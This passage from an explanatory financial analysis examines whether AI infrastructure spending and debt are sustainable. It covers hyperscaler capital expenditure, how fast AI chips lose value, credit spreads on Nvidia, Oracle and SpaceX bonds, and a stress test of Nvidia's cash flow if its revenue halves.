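These companies fail the frozen-revenue test. Anthropic, for example, had promised to spend about 13 times its yearly revenue.

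Whether AI revenue as a whole justifies the spending is harder to work out. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $740 billion in 2026. If everything they buy lasts seven years, that one year's spending adds a cost of

$740 billion ÷ 7 ≈ $106 billion a year

before electricity, staff or any return for investors. If they spend the same amount again in 2027, the cost doubles, and it keeps rising until it reaches $740 billion a year. Not all of this spending is for AI, but most of the recent increase is.

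Optimists can point out that the hyperscalers' EBITDA had grown almost as much as their debt since the end of 2024, so some of the investment is clearly earning a return. Skeptics reply that part of this growth comes from AI developers spending investors' money on cloud computing. Both are right, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of the return from AI depends on investors' money, because AI also improves older businesses such as advertising without appearing as a separate line in the accounts.

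### How long chips keep their value

That sum depends heavily on the seven-year asset life. IMF staff estimated it by dividing ten hyperscalers' property and equipment by their yearly depreciation, a method that combines buildings that last for decades with shorter-lived servers. They warn that advanced chips could become obsolete within two years.

The argument that chips have short useful lives is that each generation does more work with the same electricity. When power is scarce, an old chip that still runs can earn less than a newer one would with the same power. The Bank of England also says that a whole data center can become outdated if it can't support the newest chips.

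The case that chips have long useful lives rests on customers' behavior in 2026, when computing power was short and the Bank of England found continuing demand for older chips. A company can also move old chips to easier work when it buys new ones. But a shortage makes any used machine look valuable, so prices in 2026 are a poor guide to what the same chips would fetch in a glut. The Bank called the evidence mixed, which seems fair.

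A shorter life would cut profits sharply. Hyperscalers' property and equipment equals about 46% of a year's revenue. Spreading that cost over three years instead of seven lowers the profit margin by

46% ÷ 3 − 46% ÷ 7 ≈ 9 percentage points

which is close to the IMF's own result of just over 9. If the companies borrowed to replace the worn-out equipment, the IMF estimated that their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion, and that the price of insuring it would go up by around 60 basis points. The IMF considered this mainly a business risk, and did not yet see a threat to the financial system.

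Lenders who rely on the chips as security have more to lose. Suppose a cloud company borrows $1 billion for ten years to buy chips and repays $100 million a year. After three years it still owes $700 million. The table shows what the chips would then be worth if they lost the same amount of value each year.

| Life of the chips | Value after three years | Share of the loan covered |
|---|---|---|
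| Three years | Nothing | 0% |
| Five years | $400 million | 57% |
| Seven years | $571 million | 82% |

Most AI debt so far has paid for buildings rather than chips, according to the Bank of England. That is likely to change, since JP Morgan estimates that chips will need more than $2 trillion of funding over five years. Few lenders want to make loans as short as the chips' useful lives.

Nvidia sells more if chips wear out quickly, because its customers have to replace them sooner, but only for as long as those customers can afford to. Longer-lasting chips would make lenders safer, but Nvidia's new products would then have to compete with millions of old ones.

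### What lenders are paid for the risk

The second part of the definition depends on spreads. The table converts four of them into break-even default rates and compares these with S&P's past default rates for similar ratings. As with the default swaps, the conversion assumes a 60% loss in a default. The figure for Oracle assumes that its banks cut the spread from an opening 360 basis points to 300.

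| Debt | Spread (basis points) | Break-even default rate | Past default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, ten years, June | 50 | 0.8% a year | Under 0.1% |
| Nvidia, thirty years, June | 65 | 1.1% a year | Under 0.1% |
| SpaceX, thirty years, June | 175 | 2.9% a year | 0.3% |
| Oracle, twenty years, November | About 300 | 5.0% a year | 0.5% |

In every case the spread would cover roughly ten times the past losses on lending to similar companies, which suggests that lenders weren't undercharging for the risk.

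Past rates are a weak guide, though, because they average over many industries, whereas AI borrowers would get into trouble together. An investor who owns bonds from Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX holds loans that all depend heavily on the same forecast.

If lenders assumed that chips last seven years and they last only three, the error could be the IMF's figure of 60 basis points, about half of the spread on Amazon's longest bonds in July.

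Spreads also widened for Oracle and SpaceX as the year went on, whereas in a classic bubble weak borrowers find it easier and easier to borrow. So lenders were becoming pickier even as total borrowing grew. That could mean lenders had avoided a bubble, or that one had formed by early 2026 and was starting to deflate.

The June spread on Nvidia's notes probably compensated investors for the risk of default, but it compensated them much less for the risk that the notes' prices would fall. If the spread on the thirty-year notes widened by the 350 basis points in the Bank of England's scenario and Treasury yields stayed the same, $1,000 of notes would be worth about $640. The actual loss should be smaller, because an AA company's spread would probably widen by less than the market's and Treasury yields usually fall in a crash.

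### How a slump would reach Nvidia

If lenders decided that AI revenue would disappoint and lent only at much higher rates, companies that depend on new funding, such as AI developers and small cloud companies, would cancel orders first. Hyperscalers would follow more slowly. With little or no free cash flow left, they would have to choose between expensive debt and smaller building plans, and their shareholders would probably prefer smaller plans.

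Nvidia then loses in several ways at once. Its orders fall, and its stakes in other companies, worth $98.9 billion in July, lose value just when it might want to sell them. Customers who owe it money pay late or fail, and landlords start to claim on its guarantees.

When a start-up struggles, an ordinary investor loses only the investment, but a supplier that invested in it also loses sales. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk". Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, called it a "triple whammy" because the debts in these deals lose value too.

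Meanwhile Nvidia's own orders with its suppliers don't shrink when its customers' budgets do.

### What would happen if revenue halved

Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter was $115.8 billion, or about $463 billion at an annual rate. Half of that is $232 billion, which is about what would remain if Nvidia lost every customer except the hyperscalers, which accounted for 52% of sales.

The table shows the first year of such a slump, assuming that Nvidia has to honor all $390 billion of its supply commitments, orders nothing else, and can't use the surplus parts. The $40 billion for research, staff and other running costs is a deliberately high guess. In the milder case Nvidia spreads the supply payments evenly over three years, and in the harsher case it makes half of them in the first year.

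| First year, in billions | Payments spread evenly | Half due in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $232 | $232 |
| Suppliers | −$130 | −$195 |
| Running costs | −$40 | −$40 |
| Property and equipment | −$11 | −$11 |
| Interest on the notes | −$1 | −$1 |
| Tax at 21% | −$13 | None |
| **Cash left** | **$37** | **−$15** |
| Dividend at the present rate | −$24 | −$24 |
| **Cash left after the dividend** | **$13** | **−$39** |

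Nvidia would survive both cases. In the harsher one, it could cover the shortfall with the $56.6 billion of cash and debt securities it held in July and still pay the dividend. The second year would be easier because Nvidia's remaining supply payments would be smaller. The company would have to stop buybacks and most new investments, and its shareholders would suffer badly.

The interest on the notes hardly matters in either column, because Nvidia would pay its suppliers at least 90 times as much as its bondholders. Canceling a tenth of its supply commitments would save $13 billion a year in the milder case, compared with about $1 billion a year in this slump from repaying all the bonds.

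The case leaves out some costs and some offsetting factors. Nvidia might have to pay several billion dollars a year for cloud capacity it had agreed to rent, and some customers would never pay their bills. But Nvidia would bring in cash by collecting old bills while making fewer new sales, and it could cancel or delay some orders. The OpenAI guarantees would add little at first because the earliest leases start in fiscal 2029.

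A deeper fall would give bondholders good reason to worry. If revenue dropped by 70%, to $139 billion, Nvidia would run short by about $43 billion a year if its payments were spread evenly, and its savings would last about sixteen months without a dividend. If half the payments were due in the first year, it would be short by $108 billion. It would then have to renegotiate with suppliers, sell new shares at a low price, or borrow from the frightened lenders who had caused the slump.

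Each new supply contract increases the danger. Another $100 billion of commitments over three years would take an extra $33 billion a year out of the same reduced revenue.

### Whether November is evidence for either side

Much of the fall in Nvidia's credit in November was unrelated to a bubble in AI debt. S&P put the rating on watch because of doubts about the board, and a weak board can get any company into trouble, whether or not there is a boom. The spying and export allegations are also not evidence of whether AI customers can pay their debts.

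The rise in the price of default protection is better evidence, because it came before Huang resigned, and the jump in July followed news of huge financing deals. This gives some support to the view that the June spreads were too low.

The wider market's reaction suggests that AI debt was less fragile than the harshest critics feared, since a large shock to its central company should otherwise have done more damage. Companies in the Nasdaq stock index lost more than $4 trillion of value in the week Nvidia's shares plunged, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England found that hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but that the fall had little effect on other markets, and shares partly recovered. Average investment-grade spreads were still below 80 basis points at the end of the month.

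This is only mildly reassuring. The November shock hurt Nvidia's share price and reputation while customers were still buying everything the company could make, so it doesn't show what would happen if they stopped.
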